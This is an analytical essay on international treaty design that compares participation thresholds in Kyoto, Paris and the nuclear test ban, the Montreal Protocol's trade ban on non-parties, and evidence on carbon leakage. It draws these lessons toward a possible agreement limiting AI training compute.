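Like the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but it counted the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions and took effect 30 days after meeting both thresholds instead of 90. Governments adopted it in December 2015. On 22 April 2016, the first day it was open for signature, 175 states signed, a record according to ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 204*. By 5 October, 74 parties with 58.82% of emissions had joined, according to WRI's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle to Begin New Era*, and the agreement took effect on 4 November.

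The obvious explanation is that joining required little of each party. A party writes its own pledge and has to report on its progress, but it faces no penalty for missing its target. The Obama administration could therefore join without asking for the Senate's consent, which it would almost certainly not have got for binding cuts. The United States and China, which produced about 38% of the world's emissions, joined together in September 2016. Nobody had to offer them forest credits in return for ratifying, because the United States had already got the wording it needed in the last hours of the Paris conference, when its delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets.

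But light obligations can't fully explain why countries joined Paris so quickly, because most countries had even lighter ones under Kyoto. Of the first 55 states to ratify Kyoto, 52 had no emissions target, yet reaching 55 took more than four years from the opening for signature. Paris had 74 parties in less than six months. Kyoto's detailed rules weren't finished until late 2001, and the small states that ratified early knew that its entry into force depended on others, so they had little reason to hurry.

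Governments had a reason to join the Paris Agreement quickly in 2016, because the American election that November gave them a deadline. Once the agreement was in force, no party could give notice of withdrawal for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The agreement took effect four days before Trump was elected, so the United States could not leave until November 2020. WRI credits the efforts of many world leaders for the speed. The deadline and this diplomacy explain why countries joined so fast, but the largest emitters probably joined at all because the obligations were weak.

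### Who can block, and what happens when a party leaves

| | Kyoto | Test ban | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 55 states and 55% of industrialised states' 1990 carbon dioxide | All 44 named states | 55 parties and 55% of global greenhouse gases |
| What parties must do | Meet negotiated targets | Stop all nuclear explosions | Set and report on their own pledges |
| Who could block alone | Nobody at first, later Russia | Each of the 44 | Nobody |
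| Could it start without the largest actor? | Yes, and it did | No | Yes, but it didn't have to |
| If a party leaves after the start | The rest stay bound | The rest would stay bound | The rest stay bound |
| From adoption to entry into force | 7 years and 2 months | Not in force after 30 years | Under 11 months |

Even a list of only the five recognised nuclear powers would have kept the test-ban treaty from entering into force, because the United States and China haven't ratified it. The actual list was still longer than it needed to be. It includes Egypt, which has never tested a nuclear weapon, and a ban in force without Egypt would have been nearly as effective. The treaty's failure to enter into force therefore doesn't show that a share is better than a named list.

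A share threshold might not have worked either. The United States carried out about half of all nuclear tests, so it could have blocked the treaty alone if entry into force had required ratification by states with 55% of past tests. A state that does most of an activity has a veto under almost any useful share threshold, and frontier AI compute is even more concentrated than nuclear testing was.

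A named list of required ratifiers guarantees that the treaty won't take effect without the states that matter most. This guarantee is worth having if restraint by the other states alone would be useless or dangerous. If their restraint would still do some good, the list lets the least willing listed state block it. A share threshold can still be met if a large state refuses to ratify, but each refusal gives the remaining large states more bargaining power, and the last one needed can demand concessions in return for ratifying.

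All three thresholds also apply only once, at entry into force. Canada left Kyoto in 2012, when it was far above its target, and the protocol carried on without it. The United States left Paris in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and 194 parties remain. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty by default doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start. Russia could have ratified Kyoto in 2004 and left a few years later, and the others would have stayed bound with 44.4% of the emissions, too small a share to start the protocol. States that fear being left to restrain themselves alone would need a further clause that suspends their obligations if the share falls back below the threshold.

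### Does a threshold prevent leakage?

A threshold does prevent one kind of leakage, because until enough states have joined there is no restraint for outsiders to take advantage of.

Once the treaty starts, the threshold has no further effect on the states outside. When Kyoto took effect, Article 25 gave American and Australian industry no reason to emit less, and nothing in it discouraged a European factory from moving abroad. China had joined in August 2002, but it had no target, so production could move there as easily as to a non-party. What matters for leakage is whether a state has a limit, and a count of Kyoto's 192 parties says very little about that. (How much carbon actually leaked is a separate question, which economists have tried to measure.)

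A high threshold can still help indirectly by leaving less activity outside the agreement. Suppose outsiders can expand by at most a fifth while the agreement lasts. If they start with 38% of the activity, they can add up to 7.6 percentage points, but if they start with 10%, they can add only 2. This protection depends on outsiders being unable to grow quickly. A country with almost no AI compute today could import chips and host a large data centre within a few years, and a treaty with 90% coverage on its first day would not stop it.

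A threshold can even make the problem worse before the treaty takes effect, because it gives states time to do what they will soon have to give up. In 1995, during the test-ban talks, China exploded another device and France announced that it would resume testing. According to Hall, both governments said they needed more final tests. France finished in January 1996 and China in July, and both signed the treaty in September. An AI developer that expects a limit on training once enough states have ratified has the same reason to bring its largest runs forward, whether or not its own government plans to join.

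## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a participation threshold too, but it also gave outsiders a reason to join by banning parties from trading those chemicals with non-parties. No state remains outside the protocol, and IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard* lists 198 parties, comprising every UN member and five others.

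The best known of the chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used as coolants, aerosol propellants, foaming agents and cleaning solvents. They used halons, a related group, in fire extinguishers. Both drift into the upper atmosphere, where they break down and release chlorine or bromine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. As with carbon dioxide, a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released.

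### What the treaty bans

According to *Article 16* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states representing two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption had ratified it. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives 1986 consumption for twenty large users. The United States had 32% of their total, the European Community 30%, Japan 12% and Russia 11%. No single member of this group could block the protocol, but any two of the largest three could. By the starting date, 29 states and the Community, with more than four-fifths of world consumption, had ratified it.

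Parties had to limit both production and consumption, and the protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If the protocol had limited only production, a party could have closed its factories and imported the same chemicals, and if it had limited only consumption, those factories could have kept producing for export. The 1987 text required parties to halve both for the main CFCs by 1998, and at later meetings the parties agreed that rich countries would phase them out completely by the end of 1995.

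The measures against outsiders are in Article 4, and they came in steps.

| What parties had to do about trade with non-parties | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban imports of the main CFCs and halons | From 1 January 1990 | Took effect |
| Ban exports of the same chemicals | From 1 January 1993 | At first only for developing countries, then for every party |
| Ban imports of products containing them | Within a year of May 1992 | Covered six categories, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols |
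| Decide whether to ban imports of products made with them | By 1 January 1994 | Parties decided in 1993 not to |
| Discourage exports of technology for making or using them | From the start | Never became a ban |

The original version of UNEP's *Article 4* barred only developing countries from exporting to non-parties. Rich countries could still export to them, but after 1993 could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 20 to a non-party would have counted as consuming 80 tonnes before the change and 100 tonnes after it, so each tonne exported to a non-party used up allowance that could have gone to a buyer at home. The amended *Article 4* replaced this rule with a ban on all parties exporting to non-parties. It also treats a state that hasn't accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical.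 In 1997 the protocol had 163 parties but its 1992 Copenhagen amendment had only 72, so the trade ban still mattered for the newer chemicals.

The ban on products made with CFCs, but not containing any, would have been the broadest, because manufacturers used CFCs for purposes ranging from cleaning circuit boards to flash-freezing food. The parties' technical panel studied the idea in 1993 and found that detecting CFC traces would be very expensive where possible, and that CFC solvents left no detectable traces on electronics. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties agreed that such a ban was "not feasible" at that stage.

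A meeting of the parties could also exempt from the bans a non-party that obeyed the limits and submitted data to prove it. The first exemption went to Colombia. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* covered it from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until its membership took effect. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, any other non-party could get a provisional exemption from the export ban by declaring its compliance and sending data by 31 March 1993.

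The exemption meant that the ban penalised states for what they did rather than for refusing to sign. This would help defend the ban under world trade rules, which forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries, though no state had brought a case by 1997. An AI agreement open only to UN members would need a similar exemption because Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member.

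### How the outsiders came in

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban changed a government's mind. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and OECD judges that it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to other chemicals to cost much more than it would receive in aid. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined the protocol in 1992.

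South Korea had other reasons to join, including public concern about the ozone layer and clear signs from multinational companies that they were abandoning CFCs. Most of those electronics would have been made with CFCs rather than containing them, so the ban on products made with CFCs threatened them most. The parties dropped that ban in 1993, the year after South Korea joined, so South Korea may have been responding to a threat that the parties could not have carried out.

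China and India were harder to persuade. They had nearly 40% of the world's population but used far less of the chemicals than the United States, about 49,000 tonnes in 1986 compared with 364,000. If their consumption had grown as their people bought refrigerators, it would eventually have cancelled out the cuts elsewhere. Both could supply their own large markets, and they made clear they would join only if rich countries helped to pay.

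The 1987 text already gave developing countries ten extra years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person, but very few apart from Mexico joined in the first years. At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties agreed on a full phase-out, kept the ten-year delay so that developing countries had until 2010, and created the Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of switching. Rich countries set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million for China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

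A simple condition shows why one country responded to the ban and another to the money. Let *T* be what an outsider would lose if it could trade CFCs and CFC goods with nobody, *m* the share of the world market that the parties hold, *c* the cost of giving up CFCs, and *f* any payment for joining. Leaving aside the small benefit a country gets from its own restraint, it gains by joining when

$$mT + f > c.$$

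Suppose *c* is 6. A trading country with a *T* of 10 joins without payment once the parties hold more than 60% of the market. A large, self-sufficient country with a *T* of 3 stays out even if everyone else has joined, unless someone pays it more than 3. When that country joins, *m* rises, and the ban becomes a greater threat to the states still outside.

This is close to the OECD's account, in which the fund brought in China and India and the ban then made membership worthwhile for practically every other country. By September 1997, only 24 countries remained outside, most of them newly formed or at war, with a combined population of about 120 million. In 2009, the protocol and the ozone convention under which states had negotiated it became the first two treaties that every UN member had ratified.

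### How much of this was due to the trade ban?

Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit for the protocol's success, because it deterred both leakage and non-participation and the parties had good reason to enforce it. Parties that threatened to abandon their own CFC limits would hurt themselves by following through, whereas a trade ban can benefit the parties that impose it. If parties cut back on CFCs but keep buying refrigerators from non-parties, the factories move there, the parties lose the industry, and the ozone layer is still damaged. Refusing the imports leaves the parties better off, so non-parties can expect them to do it. The threat is more credible when more production would otherwise move.

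The parties never had to shut a major economy out for long. Barrett goes further and says that they never had to impose the restrictions, but the import ban was in force from 1990 and Colombia needed an exemption from the export ban. The OECD found very few documented cases of factories moving to escape the controls.

One objection is that the main producers might have cut back without a treaty. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits over the very long run, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or more than 60 times the cost. Barrett assumes in his model that a state loses by restraining itself alone, but on these figures the United States, the largest consumer,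 would have gained. It had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway had done the same at around that time.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested this idea in 1997, using the cuts in CFC emissions that 61 countries had made by 1989. Richer countries had cut more, in a pattern that fitted a model of each country acting in its own interest, and Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the protocol may have been more symbolic than a real case of cooperation. Their evidence explains a good deal about why rich countries started making cuts, but it ends before the import ban began and before the large developing countries joined, so it is of very little use in explaining why South Korea followed.

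Cheap substitutes are another possible explanation, closely tied to producers' interests. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, said in October 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market in volume within five years with the right incentives. As Barrett points out, the companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Some replacements were cheaper than CFCs. Texas Instruments, for example, saved more than $300,000 a year on cleaning by redesigning how it made circuit boards.

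Few people knew in 1987 that substitutes for CFCs would be cheap. American industries were insisting that no acceptable alternatives existed. In 1989 DuPont expected alternatives outside its own family of chemicals to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised that forecast to 49%. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* finds that the protocol increased research and innovation on alternatives, contrary to the view that states reach agreements only when the costs are already low. The low cost of substitutes was therefore partly a result of the treaty.

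These causes are difficult to separate using the dates on which countries joined. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) treats ratification as a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, and estimates the model from ratification dates. In this model, membership becomes more attractive over time, and each new member can also lead others to join sooner or to wait. A rush of ratifications like the one after 1990 could come from the growing appeal of membership or from new members leading others to join sooner. If substitutes were becoming cheaper for everyone, countries would have joined at about the same time even if none of them cared about the trade ban.

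The fund's contribution is easier to see, because China and India said openly that they were waiting for it. It was also inexpensive. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the protocol, argues that developing countries failed to use their strong position to get more. According to the OECD, the fund also led some countries to rapidly acquire new capacity to make the chemicals, because this increased the compensation they could claim.

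Different measures probably worked on different countries. Rich countries had enough reason to act alone, at least at first, and China and India needed the money. The trade ban probably mattered most for mid-sized economies that depended on exports and small ones that imported their CFCs. It was a weak measure on its own, since it had been in the treaty for almost three years before the London meeting, and few developing countries had joined by then.

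### Smuggling and secret production

The consumption figures for the same twenty countries and regions give a rough upper limit for ordinary leakage. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption fell by 943,000 tonnes in twelve of them and rose by 59,000 tonnes in the other eight, all of them in Asia except Mexico. If the cuts had caused every tonne of that increase, the leakage rate would have been about 6%. Excluding Russia, whose economy had collapsed, raises it only to 7%. The true rate was probably much lower, because three quarters of the increase was in China, where many households were buying their first refrigerator.

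These figures exclude illegal trade, which became a serious problem in the 1990s. The OECD reports an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year, a little under 2% of what the twenty had used in 1986. Owners of old air conditioners and refrigerators in rich countries still wanted CFCs, and black-market CFCs cost less than the alternatives. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, rich countries could make some for export to developing countries, and recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits. Smugglers therefore labelled new CFCs as recycled, or declared that cargoes were only passing through a port and then sold them there.

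Much of this trade was between parties with different deadlines, so the ban on trade with non-parties did not help. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, but they rejected a proposal to ban trade with any party that failed to set up a licensing system. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, trade now takes place under these mandatory licences.

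A larger failure came to light two decades later. All production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, should have stopped by 2010 apart from a few exempt uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, an increase of roughly 25%. They found that the decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration had slowed by about half. Old foam and equipment could not easily explain this, so the researchers concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again.

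Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source in 2019, using air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. After the discovery, China increased its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

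China had been a party for more than twenty years when emissions began to increase, so this was cheating or weak enforcement inside the treaty. A ban on trade with non-parties could not address it, particularly if builders were using the foam in China. Scientists found the emissions only because CFC-11 mixes into the air and other countries can sample it. The first published evidence still came about six years after the increase began.

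### Would a trade ban work for AI?

The ban worked because the parties held most of the world's production and demand, customs officers could recognise the goods, and users could buy substitutes. AI chips come closest to meeting these conditions. The most advanced ones depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch circuit-printing machines, so an agreement that included all three places would control most of the supply. But China makes its own chips and has a huge home market, so if it stayed out, it would be in much the same position as in 1990, when the threat of losing trade wasn't enough to make it join.

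Customs officers can identify a chip, and a server is a product containing chips, much as a refrigerator contained CFCs. But a developer outside the agreement doesn't have to import chips if it can rent them over the internet from a data centre in a country that has joined. Smuggling could also do more harm than it did with CFCs, because even 2% of the world's AI chips might be enough for a dangerous training run if they all went to one reckless developer.

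A chip ban would also go against producers' interests, because an AI agreement would mainly need to stop exports, and chipmakers would lose customers. The Montreal Protocol's import ban on CFC goods, by contrast, protected companies in the parties from foreign competition. Its original export ban did not apply to exporters in rich countries, even though they had replacements to sell. For a chipmaker, the nearest equivalent to those replacements would be a chip that could run existing models but not train new ones, if anyone could build one that buyers could not modify.

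AI services sold over the internet are more like electronics cleaned with CFCs. A model's answers don't show how much compute was used to train it, and they don't pass through customs. The parties to an AI agreement could put the burden of proof on the seller, as the Montreal parties did with Colombia, and let companies in non-member countries sell services only if they supplied records of how they trained their models. This might influence a company that needed paying customers in member countries, but it would do little about a military project or a developer that gave its models away.

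Substitutes for these services would fall further behind over time. Customers in party states could still use the models that existed when the limits began, so at first they would lose little by avoiding foreign ones. But if outsiders kept training, their models would improve, and customers would lose more each year by complying with the ban. The opposite happened under the Montreal Protocol. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while exports from Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology grew, so firms that kept using CFCs were already losing export sales.

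Border officials can identify researchers from their passports, but they can't inspect what the researchers know. Governments would also struggle to stop them leaving, because international human rights law protects the right to leave any country, with limited exceptions such as national security. Even for CFCs, parties to the treaty only agreed to "discourage" exports of the technology. Researchers could instead apply existing models or study how to make them safe, as DuPont's chemists could work on replacements for CFCs. Whether enough of them would accept that depends on the pay and on how much they want to work at the frontier, and a trade ban affects neither.

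## How much carbon leakage climate policies have caused

Ordinary leakage from the Montreal Protocol was probably well below 7%, but the protocol restricted only a few chemicals, which companies had learned to replace. Nearly every industry burns fossil fuels, so a limit on carbon dioxide could shift far more emissions to other countries. Economists using models have mostly forecast leakage rates between 5% and 25%. Studies of trade and emissions records have found some leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, but most of those on Europe's carbon market have found none.

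### How carbon leaks

When a group of countries charges its factories for emitting carbon, the steel and cement they make become more expensive. Customers buy more from countries without a charge, where factories expand and emit more. *Climate policy and the 'carbon haven' effect* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) calls the countries with laxer rules "carbon havens". Production can move there without any plant closing if companies build their next plants abroad. More production moves when customers care less about where their steel comes from.

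Emissions can also leak without any factory moving. If the parties burn less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall and everyone else burns more. Gerlagh and Kuik (2007), in *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers*, derive a leakage rate for this channel alone, which can be rearranged as

$$L = \frac{(1-\theta)D}{\psi + (1-\theta)D}.$$

Here θ is the parties' share of the world's fuel use. *D* is the percentage by which outsiders increase their use when the price falls by 1%, and ψ is the percentage by which producers cut their output. With *D* equal to 1, the formula gives these rates:

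| How much producers cut output when the price falls by 1% | Parties use 50% of the fuel | Parties use 90% of the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 50% |
| 1% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% |

If the parties use half the world's fuel and ψ is 1, a cut of 100 barrels lowers the price until producers pump 67 fewer barrels and outsiders burn 33 more. If producers sell the same amount at any price, outsiders burn every barrel the parties give up.

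Gerlagh and Kuik also model relocation alone, with each country's factories buying fuel in a national market. In this version, fuel supply has the opposite effect. If outsiders can get more fuel without paying a higher price, their factories replace all the lost production and leakage reaches 100%. If their fuel supply is fixed, their emissions can't rise. They compared both versions with results from larger models of the world economy, and the fuel-price version matched them better.

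Technology can reduce leakage. A limit on carbon makes clean technology more valuable, so companies develop more of it, and countries without a limit may adopt it because it saves them money. *Carbon Leakage Revisited* (Di Maria and van der Werf, 2006) models this with two identical countries, only one of which caps its emissions. When inventors can't choose between improving energy-intensive production and the alternative, leakage is always positive but below 100%. Giving them that choice never raises leakage and usually lowers it.

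Leakage becomes negative in this model only if a 1% rise in the price of energy relative to labour reduces the relative use of energy by more than 2%. The cap then shrinks the market for energy-using machines so much that inventors concentrate on other machines. Factories in both countries use the new machines, so the country without a cap emits less too. Di Maria and van der Werf call it an open empirical question whether demand for fossil energy is that responsive. They assume that both countries can use every invention and enforce patents, which makes it easy for technology to spread.

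Gerlagh and Kuik added the spread of technology to a large economic model and found that leakage becomes negative when the spread is "moderate". They found the same in the published version, *Spill or leak?* (2014). Negative carbon leakage is therefore possible in theory, but the simulated result depends on how quickly outsiders take up the technology.

Negative leakage can also occur without new technology. Firms often cut emissions by replacing fuel with labour and capital, which can leave less of both for other producers, who then make less and emit less. Using a model with many countries and goods, Elliott and Fullerton found that this effect outweighs ordinary leakage only under some conditions, which depend on how easily firms can replace carbon with labour or capital and how easily consumers can switch to untaxed goods.

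### What the models forecast

*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies dated 2004 to 2012. Without a border charge (a tax on the carbon emitted in making imports), the leakage rate was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%, and no estimate was negative. With a border charge, the mean was 6%. After allowing for other differences between the studies, Branger and Quirion estimated that the charge lowered the leakage rate by about 6 percentage points.

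Most of the studies used models of the whole world economy, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The rest covered only industries such as cement or steel. The whole-economy models gave leakage rates about 6 percentage points higher, probably because they include the fuel-price channel. A border charge makes foreign steel more expensive for the parties, but it can't prevent leakage through that channel, because power stations elsewhere can still burn the coal the parties no longer want.

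The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent studies would be. All but one of the whole-economy models used the same trade database, and 14 of the 25 studies came from a single journal issue. Branger and Quirion also point out that modellers compare their results with earlier ones and can adjust their models' settings in response. Even so, Branger and Quirion's statistical analysis leaves about half of the variation between estimates unexplained.

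In that journal issue, *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) reported a comparison the three had organised, in which twelve groups of modellers worked on the same questions. The groups found that border charges reduce leakage and protect heavy industry in the countries that impose them, but save the world very little overall. The charges mainly move part of the cost of climate policy onto countries outside the agreement. The paper adds that this could persuade outsiders to join or could start a trade war.

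Larger coalitions leak less. Branger and Quirion use a statistical analysis to predict a leakage rate of 17% if Europe alone cuts its emissions by a fifth, 12% if the industrialised countries other than Russia do, and 10% if China joins them. The ranges are wide, from 7% to 27% for Europe and from −3% to 22% for the largest group, but the trend makes sense because a larger coalition leaves fewer places for production to go and fewer buyers for cheap fuel.

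### What it takes for a policy to backfire

The highest forecast is much further from the mean. In *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, Babiker (2005) forecast leakage rates of up to 130%. At that rate, emissions limits in industrialised countries would raise global emissions.

Babiker's model has a few large companies that react to one another's decisions, and their costs per tonne fall as they produce more. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the high leakage rates also depend on treating products from different countries as identical. Under these assumptions, some relocation leads to more. A foreign steelmaker that gains a few customers can lower its price and take the rest, because nobody pays extra to keep buying from the old supplier.

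If all production moves abroad, the leakage rate is 100% when the foreign factories are as clean as the ones they replace, and higher when they are dirtier. Suppose a factory emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of metal and its foreign rival emits 1.3. If the rival takes over all production, each tonne of metal adds 1.3 tonnes of emissions abroad for the 1 tonne cut at home, a leakage rate of 130%. Relocation therefore causes a policy to raise total emissions when nearly all production moves to dirtier factories.

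The IPCC considered such outcomes unlikely in practice. Steel and cement are expensive to ship, their buyers care about delivery times and grades, and a steelworks that has already been paid for can keep running on thin margins.

### Carbon in Kyoto's imports

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for some countries and not others, so economists could look for leakage in real data. Aichele and Felbermayr estimated the emissions that each country's imports caused abroad by combining trade records with data on what each industry buys from other industries and how much carbon dioxide it emits. The data in their 2010 paper covered 12 sectors in 38 countries from 1995 to 2005.

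*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* found that a binding emissions target raised the carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%. Those imports also became about 3% more carbon-intensive, so countries with targets were importing both more goods and dirtier ones.

The 8% compares the increase with earlier imports, so it isn't a leakage rate, which would compare the increase with the cut in emissions at home. Suppose a country's imports from countries without targets had embodied 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. An 8% rise would add 16 million tonnes. If the target reduced the country's own emissions by 100 million tonnes, the leakage rate through these imports would be 16%, but if it reduced them by only 20 million, the rate would be 80%.

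In a set of lecture slides, Felbermayr (2018) compared countries' territorial emissions with their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from producing everything a country consumes, wherever it is made. He compared the years before 2001 with 2004–2007. Countries that already planned to cut emissions might have been more willing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, so he used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would ratify. He reasoned that joining the court shows a general willingness to accept treaties but shouldn't itself affect emissions.

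He found that Kyoto reduced territorial emissions but had no effect on footprints. The safer conclusion is that trade offset an important part of the cut, although the result taken literally implies that it offset all of it. A full offset would be far more leakage than most models forecast. The study could have missed a modest fall in footprints, and some of the extra imports could have come from other countries with targets. The data also stop before Kyoto's first binding period (2008 to 2012), so they show how countries responded to ratification and early policies.

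### The European carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a more direct test, because it puts a price on carbon. Since 2005, power stations and large industrial plants have had to hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the total number of allowances, and companies can trade them. By 2021 the system covered about 14,000 sites and roughly 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions.

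Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for leakage in trade flows. If the carbon price was driving production abroad, imports should have risen most in the sectors where it cost the most. They used four measures of how strict the system was for each sector, measured trade both in money and in embodied carbon, and found no evidence of leakage. In their preliminary results, the cost of the carbon embedded in a product ranged from 0.1% to 50% of its price, so the lack of an effect wasn't simply due to every sector facing the same low cost.

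Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for leakage within multinationals. Companies that already have factories in several countries should find it easiest to shift production, so leakage ought to appear there first. The researchers used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals had reported to investors, by region, for 2007 to 2014. Of these companies, 261 had plants in the trading system. If the system caused leakage, the European share of emissions should have fallen in these 261 companies compared with the others.

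It fell by 0.4 percentage points a year relative to the other companies, and rose by 0.1 points among manufacturers in the sectors that the European Commission considered most likely to move. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude that leakage within these companies was no higher than 14%. Regulated companies even appear to have reduced their emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they used cleaner technology everywhere or because higher costs reduced their sales worldwide.

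The companies reported their own emissions, which could be a weakness, but the European figures closely matched official, audited records, with a correlation of 0.88. A more important limit is that the study can't detect leakage between companies, which happens when a European company loses customers to a foreign rival.

Other studies that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues review are less reassuring about some firms. In Germany, the trading system encouraged investment abroad, but mainly by a small group of companies that had little capital tied up in buildings and machines and so could move more easily. In Italy, it slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on production at existing ones. A study across many countries also found that companies headquartered in places with strict environmental laws emit less at home and more abroad.

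### Why measured leakage is lower than forecast

The simplest explanation is that the carbon price was low. The average allowance price in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' data was about €10 a tonne. Making a tonne of steel from iron ore emits roughly 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the charge came to about €20 on a product worth several hundred euros. Few companies would build a steelworks abroad to save €20 a tonne. *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond*, a report published by the UK government, adds that a low price makes the system's effects hard to separate from other changes in the economy.

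Many companies didn't pay even €10 a tonne, because the EU gave them free allowances. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes at a price of €10 a tonne and gets 90 allowances free. It pays €100 instead of €1,000. If it cuts its emissions to 80 tonnes, it no longer has to buy 10 allowances and can sell 10, so it is €200 better off. The reward for cutting is still €10 a tonne, but the bill for staying in Europe is 90% lower. A factory that closes usually loses its free allowances, which gives it another reason to stay. The number of free allowances depends on how much risk of leakage the EU sees in each sector (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, 2024, *A positive trade-off*).

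These explanations are about the policy, but part of the gap comes from the methods. If Europe's cuts make coal cheaper worldwide, regulated and unregulated companies both burn more of it abroad, so a comparison between them shows no difference. Studies of trade in manufactured goods largely miss this fuel-price effect too. The whole-economy models include it, and it makes up much of the leakage they forecast.

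So the two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The measured upper bound on leakage within companies is 14%, which is also the average forecast for leakage through all channels together, and it doesn't rule out a fair amount of leakage. The European studies show fairly convincingly that a low carbon price, softened by free allowances, didn't cause industry to move away on a large scale, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a strict policy.

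In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' model, leakage doesn't rise steadily with the carbon price, so measurements at €10 a tonne can't simply be scaled up. At very low prices, companies shift a few emissions abroad because new technology isn't worth the investment. As the price rises, they invest in cleaner methods and use them everywhere, which can reduce emissions abroad. If the price rises further still, so little production remains in Europe that investing in cleaner plants there is no longer worthwhile, and leakage becomes positive again. Allowances have cost several times €10 since 2021, and the EU has begun to give away fewer of them.

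### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free allowances in the most exposed sectors with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report the emissions from producing these goods since October 2023, and have owed the charge on those emissions since 1 January 2026. The charge is roughly what a European producer would pay for allowances, less any carbon price already paid abroad. Free allowances for the same sectors shrink each year until they end in 2034.

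Data for a full year of trade under the charge isn't available yet. Importers will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, and their first annual declarations are due that September. Even a clear fall in imports during 2026 could be misleading, because companies had a reason to stock up before the charge began. The charge will also start low, since European producers still get most of their free allowances and importers receive a matching discount.

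The EU's border charge may reduce leakage by less than the six points found in the models. In 87% of the modelled cases with a border charge, exporters got a refund of their carbon costs, which by itself lowered leakage by about 4 points. The EU's charge began without such a refund, so European steelmakers that lose their free allowances could lose customers in other countries. The modelled charges that reduced leakage most covered every sector, but the EU's covers only a few. A carmaker can still avoid the charge by making parts from cheap steel abroad and importing them. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the charge to some goods made mostly of steel or aluminium.

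Foreign producers can also rearrange their sales. A company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, without changing how it makes either. The parties to an AI agreement would face the same problem if they admitted only AI services whose models were trained within agreed limits. A foreign developer could sell a compliant model in their markets while training a much larger one for use at home.

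### Training runs that move

Moving a training run abroad is easier than moving a steelworks, if a suitable data centre exists there. The developer has no ore to ship and can send the finished model back over the internet. Cloud companies with sites in many countries resemble the multinationals that economists expected to cause the most leakage, and small, mobile AI firms resemble the German companies that did invest abroad.

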